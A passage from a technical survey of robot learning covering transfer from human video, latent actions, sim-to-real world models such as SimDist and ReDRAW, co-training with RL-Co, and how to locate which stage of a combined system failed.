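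Removing the visual mismatch completely gave only 32.5 per cent, so the person's appearance was not the main obstacle. The policy had trouble working out three-dimensional positions from half an hour of images. With far more video, a policy might learn to do this without being given the positions.

HumanEgo's success also depends on two simplifications. The grasp command is only "open" or "closed", so the policy never has to infer how hard the person pressed. The software also assumes that an object stays fixed in the hand once grasped, so the method can't handle tasks where the object slips or turns between the fingers. Accuracy levels off at about 1 cm. Success falls sharply if a single ordinary camera replaces the glasses' hand tracking, so the method can't yet use most internet video.

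Other methods in this group extract less than a full motion. Some predict where to touch an object, although a place that suits a finger may not suit a gripper. Others estimate how close the task is to completion and use the estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning. The robot may then learn to exploit errors in the estimate, as a planner exploits errors in its model. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing such estimates on failed attempts too.

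### Using video only to learn what to look at

R3M, a network from the third group, trained on Ego4D videos and then supplied image features to robot policies. Part of its training relied on the order of frames. Zhao and colleagues write a typical objective of this kind for three frames $i$, $j$ and $k$ in order from one video and a frame $x$ from another. If $S$ measures how similar two frames' features are, the network minimises

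$$-\log\frac{e^{S(i,j)}}{e^{S(i,j)} + e^{S(i,k)} + e^{S(i,x)}}.$$

An engineer can train an image encoder on human video so that frames close in time get more similar features than frames that are far apart or from different videos. The engineer then trains a policy on robot demonstrations, with these features as its input. Because the videos affect only the features, the robot never has to imitate a human movement.

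However, frames that are close in time can require different actions. For example, the robot needs to act differently just after the gripper loses the block than just before. Features that change too smoothly over time may hide this difference.

In Zhao and colleagues' simulated tests, R3M did almost as well as networks trained on videos of the target tasks, although it was trained only on videos of people. Pretrained features worked best when the policy was trained first with the image network fixed, and then both were trained together. In that second stage, the robot's own demonstrations could correct features that didn't suit it.

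*Ego Guidance* (2026) tests a newer version of this approach. A shared network receives the current image and an instruction. One attached network predicts the robot's next actions, and another predicts the features of a future image. Robot data train both, but human video, which has no action labels, trains only the image predictor and the shared network. The robot acts without the image predictor, so the video can help only by improving the shared network.

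This system was first trained on 230 hours of robot data together with 0, 150, 450 or 1,500 hours of human video, and then on demonstrations of the test tasks. Adding video hardly changed success on the standard simulated tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of those tasks with altered lighting, backgrounds, layouts and other conditions, success rose steadily with the amount of video. This fits the idea that video mainly broadens the range of images covered in training, though the tests involved no physical robot.

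Video quality also mattered. Training with unfiltered Ego4D video produced a worse policy than training on robot data alone. After the researchers removed clips with unstable motion or no visible hands, training with the remaining footage, about a quarter of the original, produced a better policy than robot data alone. With the number of clips fixed, choosing more varied scenes, objects or interactions didn't consistently help.

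On a real two-armed robot, Ego Guidance succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, against 22 of 50 for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence trained on a large amount of robot data. That difference is too small to show which system is better. With changed lighting, changed backgrounds or distracting objects, Ego Guidance succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts over two tasks, and π0.5 in 28 of 60. The real-robot version of Ego Guidance had also trained on about 8,000 hours of robot data and between 57 and 220 demonstrations of each task. Since the researchers didn't compare it with the same model trained without human video, these results don't show how much the video contributed.

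### What a latent action encodes

A *latent action* is a learned code for the change between video frames. LAPA, a method from the survey's fourth group, uses these codes in place of the missing commands.

1. An inverse model receives two frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and outputs a code $z_t$ from a small set.
2. A forward model receives $o_t$ and $z_t$ and tries to reconstruct $o_{t+1}$. Both models train to reduce the reconstruction error.
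3. A policy learns to predict the code from the current image and an instruction.
4. The engineer replaces the part of the policy that outputs codes with one that outputs robot commands, and trains it on robot demonstrations.

The set of codes has to be small. Otherwise $z_t$ could contain a copy of the next frame and give the policy no useful information about the action. But a small code will keep whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, which may not be the person's action.

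Suppose there are only two codes. Between frames, the camera turns left or right, which changes 5,000 pixels by +1 or −1. Independently, the hand opens or closes, which changes another 100 pixels by +1 or −1. With no code, the forward model's best guess is no change, with a squared error of 5,100. Using the two codes for the camera's direction reduces the error to 100, while using them for the hand reduces it only to 5,000. Training therefore makes the codes represent the camera's direction, and they contain no information about the hand. Four codes could represent both, but real video contains many other changes, such as shadows and people walking past.

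This also affects how many true action labels the robot needs. In the ideal case, each code corresponds to exactly one command, so one labelled example of each code is enough. With 256 equally common codes, collecting those examples takes about 1,570 labelled transitions on average, or under three minutes of data at ten commands a second. If the code records only the camera's direction, each code occurs equally often with an opening and a closing hand, and the engineer can't tell from the code which one the person did, however many labels there are. Real systems probably lie between these extremes, so the amount of unlabelled video is a poor guide to how much labelled data they need.

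Several methods make the codes follow the action. UniVLA gives the models a description of the task, which helps them ignore unrelated changes. MVP-LAM requires a code inferred from one camera to predict what a second camera sees, so encoding movement of the first camera alone doesn't help. Another method uses outlines of the hands to separate their motion from the background. In villa-X, the codes also have to help predict a robot's states and actions. All of these methods need something that ordinary internet video lacks, such as task descriptions, a second camera or robot recordings.

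To check that the codes follow the action, Wang and colleagues recommend testing whether the codes predict true actions and remain stable when the viewpoint changes, as well as measuring task success.

Some systems keep the forward model and use it for planning. DreamDojo learns from human video how scenes change after a latent action, then uses robot data to connect its predictions to real commands. As with other learned models, there is a risk that the planner will exploit the model's errors.

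### Whether scale closes the embodiment gap

*EgoScale* (2026) makes the strongest claim for scale. It trained a vision-language-action model on more than 20,000 hours of human video to control multi-fingered robot hands. The error in predicting human actions fell linearly with the logarithm of the amount of video, and lower error strongly predicted better performance on real robots. The paper concludes that transfer from humans to robots is fundamentally a matter of scale.

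A logarithmic trend means that each doubling of the data gives the same improvement. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours multiplies the data by 20, so the same improvement again would take 400,000 hours. The trend also describes how well the model predicts *human* actions. Before the robots performed the tasks, the model was trained further on matched human and robot data. There was little of this data compared with the video, but the robot results depend on both. According to the paper, the embodiment gap should also shrink as robots become more like people, which would be a change in hardware rather than in the amount of video.

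In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech varied the amount of robot data instead. They started with versions of π0.5 that had trained on more or less diverse robot data, then trained each one further on equal parts of robot data and human video. They treated the person as another kind of robot and took the hand's path as its action. The 14 hours of human video showed a home, objects or a rule that didn't appear in the robot data for the same kind of task.

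| Test | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

These results are for the version with the most varied robot training. The human video gave no clear benefit to versions with little robot training. As the robot data became more varied, the model's internal features for human and robot images also overlapped more. This overlap may explain why transfer improved, but it doesn't prove it on its own.

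In the egg task, the robot had already learned from its own data to pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it placed them without regard to colour. It learned from the human video which egg belonged in which carton. Kareer and colleagues used only the robot data to teach it when to open or close the gripper, and didn't try to infer this from the person's hand. They also asked the people in the videos to repeat each task and keep their hands in view, which people in ordinary internet video rarely do.

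So the amount of robot data is what mattered in this study. More human video might have helped too, but the study doesn't support the idea that video can replace robot experience. HumanEgo could do without robot demonstrations only because its designers specified by hand how two fingers correspond to the gripper's two jaws and how each arm's joints determine the gripper's position. An engineer with 20,000 hours of video of people pushing blocks would still need either robot data or a hand-specified mapping of this kind.

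## Systems that combine simulation, learned models and video

To teach a robot from human video, engineers often use a simulator to work out the missing motor commands, then correct the result with a few minutes of practice on the real robot. The simulator, the learned model and the video become stages of one system. For the block task, a video could show the path the block should follow, a simulator could compute the forces that move it, and recordings of the real arm could improve the estimate of friction. Each stage passes its output to a stage with different data, so each can add a distribution shift.

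### Whether the gaps add up

Suppose an engineer trains a network to imitate a simulator and then uses the network to predict a policy's return. For any fixed policy,

$$J_{\text{net}} - J_{\text{real}} = \left(J_{\text{net}} - J_{\text{sim}}\right) + \left(J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}\right).$$

The total gap is the sum of the signed gaps at each stage, so gaps with opposite signs can cancel. In the toy problem, the gentle-push policy has a return of 16.9 on the real table and 18.2 in a simulator with a slip rate of 5.5 per cent. If the network wrongly estimates the simulator's slip rate as 10 per cent, it predicts a return of 16.9, which matches the real table, so the total gap is zero even though each stage is off by 1.3.

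If an engineer then fits the network more closely to the simulator, its prediction will rise to 18.2 and become less accurate for the real arm. Improving one stage can therefore make the whole system worse. The errors may also not cancel for other policies, and a planner that compares many policies will tend to pick one whose performance both stages overestimate.

### World models that begin in a simulator

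In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train a world model in a simulator and correct only part of it on the robot. In their method, SimDist, an encoder turns camera images and joint readings into a short list of numbers called the *latent state*. A dynamics network predicts how a sequence of commands will change the latent state, and two other networks estimate the resulting reward and long-term value. A planner uses these estimates to choose the commands.

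| Part of the model | Training data | Treatment on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Simulated observations with randomised appearance | Frozen |
| Dynamics | Simulated transitions, including mistakes | Retrained on the robot's own recordings |
| Reward and value | Scores computed from the simulator's exact state | Frozen |

The physics differs between the simulator and the robot, but in both, a peg close to its hole is better than one far away. The frozen reward and value networks only have to rank real situations correctly. Retraining the dynamics model is then ordinary supervised learning, and nobody has to supply rewards for the robot.

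A simulated expert makes few mistakes, so its data would give a planner little information about bad commands. Levy and colleagues therefore let less-trained versions of the expert take over during some attempts and inserted short bursts of random commands. They measured the benefit in simulation.

| Training data for the world model | Peg insertion | Screwing in a table leg |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 90% | 85% |
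| Half of the mixture | 72% | 61% |
| A tenth of the mixture | 6% | 2% |
| Expert data only, same amount as the full mixture | 10% | 5% |

Removing the mistakes was almost as harmful as removing 90% of the data. This fits the usual problem with planners, which exploit a model's errors where the model has little data.

The hardware tests used the same two assembly tasks on a UR5e arm and two walking tasks on a four-legged Unitree Go2, one over slippery slopes and one over memory foam. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any method it was compared with. In the assembly tasks, it also had 1.5 to 2 times as many successes per minute as before it practised on the robot.

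Some of this advantage may come from the rewards. In the assembly tasks, two of the competing methods learned only from success or failure, whereas SimDist had a detailed reward learned in simulation. SimDist still did better in the walking tests, which are a fairer comparison because every method used its reward network. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen value network can limit progress once it no longer distinguishes good attempts from slightly better ones.

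ReDRAW, a method that Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, changes the model less. It freezes the simulator-trained dynamics as well and adds a small correction learned from real data. If $u$ is the list of scores that the dynamics network gives to the possible next latent states, the corrected probabilities are

$$\hat P_{\text{real}} = \text{softmax}(u + e),$$

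where $e$ is the correction and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the toy problem, the simulator gives a gentle push a 94.5 per cent chance of keeping contact. Lowering the score for contact by 0.65 reduces this to the real 90 per cent.

The tests used a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that follows a lane using a camera. A person drove it for about 17 minutes to collect the real data, which included no rewards. The uncorrected policy could complete laps but strayed far from the centre of the lane, while the policy trained with the correction stayed close to it. In a harder test, the researchers reversed the effect of every command, and ReDRAW was the only method that still completed laps. Each method had 20 attempts from four training runs.

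Reversed steering is a large shift that a simple rule can describe. A table with a few waxed patches might be harder for ReDRAW to correct for, even if the average friction hardly changed, because the correction would have to depend on the block's position. Lanier and colleagues suggest that small datasets may be enough only for simple changes. In one simulated task, cutting the real-environment data from 40,000 steps to 10,000 made even ReDRAW overfit.

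Both methods evaluate the corrected dynamics by comparing predicted latent states with those the frozen encoder produces from real observations, so an error in the encoder can go undetected. If the encoder places the block 2 cm too far left in every real image, the dynamics network can learn to predict that wrong position perfectly, and its error falls to zero while the arm keeps missing the block. On the slippery slope, SimDist's prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019 after retraining. That drop could occur even with a faulty encoder, but Levy and colleagues also translated the predictions into foot positions and found that they closely matched the real slip.

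### When the same observation has a different meaning

A latent state can be misleading even if the camera works perfectly. Suppose a policy with memory gives the block a test push, and the block slides 12.7 cm. In the simulator, the gripper always releases the block at 1 m/s, so this distance corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.4. On a real arm that releases the block at 1.12 m/s, the same distance corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5. The policy forms the same latent state in both cases, but on the real arm that state corresponds to a table with more friction. This is *latent representation shift*, a difference between training and deployment in what a latent state corresponds to.

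The harm done by an error in the friction coefficient depends on the next stage of the system. Suppose a policy is trained with a friction coefficient of 0.4, but the real coefficient is 0.5. To slide the block 1 m, the policy commands a launch at 2.80 m/s. If the real arm releases every push 12 per cent too fast, the block leaves at about 3.13 m/s, which is the right speed for the real friction, and the two errors cancel. If the arm releases only slower pushes too fast, the block leaves at 2.80 m/s and stops after 80 cm.

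Lanier and colleagues suspect a related problem in DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent that carries information forward in a recurrent network. Without adaptation, it drove the real Duckiebot off the track in every attempt. Their own model, which uses only the current observation when driving, completed laps. They speculate that DreamerV3 failed because the real dynamics produced sequences its recurrent network had not encountered, making its latent states inaccurate.

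This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in more than their use of memory and the researchers did not report measuring the latent states directly. A stronger test would be to run matched simulated and real histories through the same network and compare the results. Another useful test would be to clear the network's memory during a drive and check whether the driving improved.

SimDist provides more direct evidence that the later networks depend on a stable encoding. When Levy and colleagues let the encoder change during practice on the robot, the system lost all its performance, because the frozen reward and value networks received latent states unlike those in their training data. But retraining the encoder caused that mismatch, so the result doesn't show that moving from simulation to the robot would cause one by itself. With the encoder frozen, the estimated value rose during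 a successful real peg insertion and fell sharply when the robot dropped the peg in another attempt. The latent states apparently kept enough of their meaning for the planner to use, at least in those two attempts.

### Practising in simulation while imitating real demonstrations

Engineers can train one policy on simulated and real data together instead of correcting a model of the dynamics. *Beyond Imitation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RL-Co, which does this for vision-language-action models in two stages.

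1. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones.
2. It practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations.

The second stage minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,L_{\text{BC}}(\text{real}),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss in the simulator, $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the imitation loss on real demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the weight of imitation. The imitation term discourages the policy from adopting behaviour that works only in the simulator. However, the demonstrations cover only states that the human operator reached. If simulated practice teaches the policy how to recover a dropped object, no real data may be available to check that skill.

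The simulator was deliberately rough. Its robot, camera angle and layout resembled the real ones, but its textures, lighting and objects did not match exactly. The researchers adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its hand stayed within about 2 cm of the real hand's path when both arms received the same commands.

The table gives real success rates for a version of π0.5 that had to put an object in a bowl.

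| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the first stage | 0% |
| Demonstrations with appearance varied by a video model | 67.2% |
| Imitation of a simulated expert's attempts, plus real demonstrations | 75% |
| RL-Co | 81.3% |

This system performs worse without either real demonstrations or simulated practice. It is less clear that the policy has to do the practising itself, because the 75 per cent comes from only 32 attempts and the difference from RL-Co could be chance. The drawer-opening task provides better evidence. With the same 20 real demonstrations, imitation of ordinary simulated demonstrations gave 10 per cent success, imitation of a simulated expert 20 per cent, and RL-Co 65 per cent. The tests were small, with 20 attempts for RL-Co, and the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the results varied.

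The real demonstrations for the bowl task included toy fruit and vegetables but no bowls or gloves to pick up. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists Shi and colleagues' system, RL-Co, at 81.3 per cent in familiar conditions, 70 per cent with unseen starting states and 56.3 per cent with unseen objects. In the starting-state test, the robot's hand began 5 cm from its usual position and turned by 30 degrees. Shi and colleagues report that RL-Co generalised better than imitation alone. Its larger drop with unseen objects is unsurprising for a glove, since the simulator treats every object as rigid.

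When intermediate versions of the policy were also tested on the robot, real success generally rose with simulated success. So in these two tasks, most of what the policy learned in simulation was useful on the real robot, at least while real demonstrations continued to constrain the policy.

Images may still be insufficient when success depends on contact. *TacCoRL* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds touch sensors to a similar combination of joint training and simulated practice. The aim is to teach the policy how to react to contact readings just before a failure, in situations that recorded data seldom contain. The touch readings create another possible mismatch, because the simulated sensor may not respond to contact as the real one does.

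### Human motion tracked in a simulator

A simulator can also supply some of what a human video lacks. To make a humanoid robot copy a person's movement, engineers usually fit the movement to the robot's body and then train a policy in simulation to follow it.

| Stage | Source of its data | Possible new mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the person's pose | Video or motion capture | Joints and contact points in the wrong place |
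| Retarget the motion | The estimated pose | Movements that the robot's body can't make |
| Learn to track the motion | Simulated practice | Wrong friction, motor response or delays |
| Run the policy | Real sensors and motors | None, but all earlier errors can affect the result |

A typical tracking reward is

$$r_t = e^{-k\|q_t - q_t^{\text{ref}}\|^2},$$

where $q_t$ is the robot's pose, $q_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the retargeted human pose, and $k$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The video contains no motor commands, but the policy can try different ones until the simulated body follows the motion. The simulator computes the resulting contact forces.

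Those forces suit the simulated robot but may not suit the real one. For example, if the simulated pads have a friction coefficient of 0.6, a gripper that lifts the 0.5 kg block by pressing on opposite sides needs to press with at least 4.1 N. A policy that also learns to save effort may settle just above that. Real pads with a coefficient of 0.4 need 6.1 N, so the robot drops the block. The simulator has replaced an unknown human force with a known robot force that is wrong for the real pads. Randomising the coefficient down to 0.35 would teach the policy to press with about 7 N, which is enough for the real pads.

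Simulation can also remove errors from earlier stages. If the estimated pose puts a foot 2 cm below the floor, the simulated floor stops it, and the policy learns the nearest movement that the robot can make. But if the estimate puts the hand 1 cm to the side of the block, the tracking reward can't reveal the error, because it measures only how closely the robot matches that estimate. A reward for the block's motion would reveal the error if the engineer knows how the block moved.

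Whole-body movements such as walking or dancing probably tolerate these errors better than handling objects does, for the same reason that walking transfers from a simulator more easily than grasping. Jumping tolerates them less well, because once the robot has left the floor, it can do little to correct a push that was too weak.

### Video models as simulators

Engineers can replace a physics simulator with a video model and use the images it predicts to score or train a policy. The scores can track real success rates closely, as in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, but some models make tasks look too easy and others too hard.

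Good agreement for existing policies does not show that a new policy can safely train inside the model. Suppose a careful grasp works 70 per cent of the time, both in the model and in reality. A hasty grasp works 30 per cent of the time in reality, but the model shows four-fifths of its misses as successes. The hasty grasp then appears to succeed in

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 86\%$$

of attempts, so training favours it. If the engineer scores the trained policy in the same model, the score is also 86 per cent. The scoring stage repeats the training stage's error and conceals it. A physics simulator might reveal the problem if its errors were different, and real attempts certainly could.

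A video model can also be used without letting the policy act in it. For the baseline with altered demonstrations, Shi and colleagues used one to vary the appearance of the recordings. This exposes the policy to new images but not to new actions or their results. The policy can learn to recognise the block on a differently coloured table, but it has no examples of what to do after dropping the block. The baseline reached 67.2 per cent success, compared with 81.3 per cent for RL-Co.

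SimDist's results suggest that video models would benefit from more recorded failures. A physics simulator could easily supply these, but a video model trained on them might also learn the simulator's inaccurate friction. The training data would cover more failures, but engineers would need real ones to test whether the added coverage outweighed any errors in the learned dynamics.

### Finding the stage that failed

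When a combined system fails, its final score doesn't show which stage caused the failure. To find out, an engineer can replace one component with a more reliable one, keep the others fixed, and repeat the same attempts.

| Replacement | Likely fault if the system improves |
|---|---|
| Positions from a tracking system instead of the encoder's estimate | Perception |
| Measured outcomes of candidate commands instead of predicted ones | Learned dynamics |
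| Real returns instead of value estimates when ranking recorded attempts | Value network |
| A motion recorded by steering the robot instead of a retargeted human motion | Pose estimation or retargeting |
| Forces measured in successful real grasps instead of forces learned in simulation | Simulated contact |

A replacement component has to use the same format as the original. A value network trained on latent states would fail if given raw positions, even if the positions were exact. SimDist's performance dropped for this reason after its encoder changed. A failed attempt to retrain a component also doesn't prove that the original was accurate, because there may have been too little data.

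Testing components one at a time can also miss faults that interact. Suppose a policy has the following success rates for each combination of simulated or real images and simulated or real dynamics.

| | Simulated dynamics | Real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | 95% | 30% |
| Real images | 35% | 20% |

On the real robot, replacing the real images with simulated ones raises success by 10 percentage points, replacing the real dynamics raises it by 15, and replacing both raises it by 75. In the simulator, introducing real images lowers success by 60 points, and introducing real dynamics lowers it by 65. Either mismatch alone makes most attempts fail, so fixing only one helps little.

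The engineer therefore needs all four combinations. Averaging each component's effect over the two orders of replacement assigns 35 points of the 75-point loss to the images and 40 to the dynamics. The engineer can combine simulated images with real dynamics by tracking the real objects and drawing the matching simulated scene for the policy. The opposite combination is harder because it needs realistic images of events that happened only in the simulator. A video model could generate them, but its errors would affect the test.

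These comparisons also require many attempts. With 20 attempts per condition, the difference between success rates of 20 and 30 per cent has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to detect the difference reliably. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 150 attempts per condition. Engineers can easily run that many in simulation, but in the conditions with real dynamics somebody has to put the block back after each attempt.
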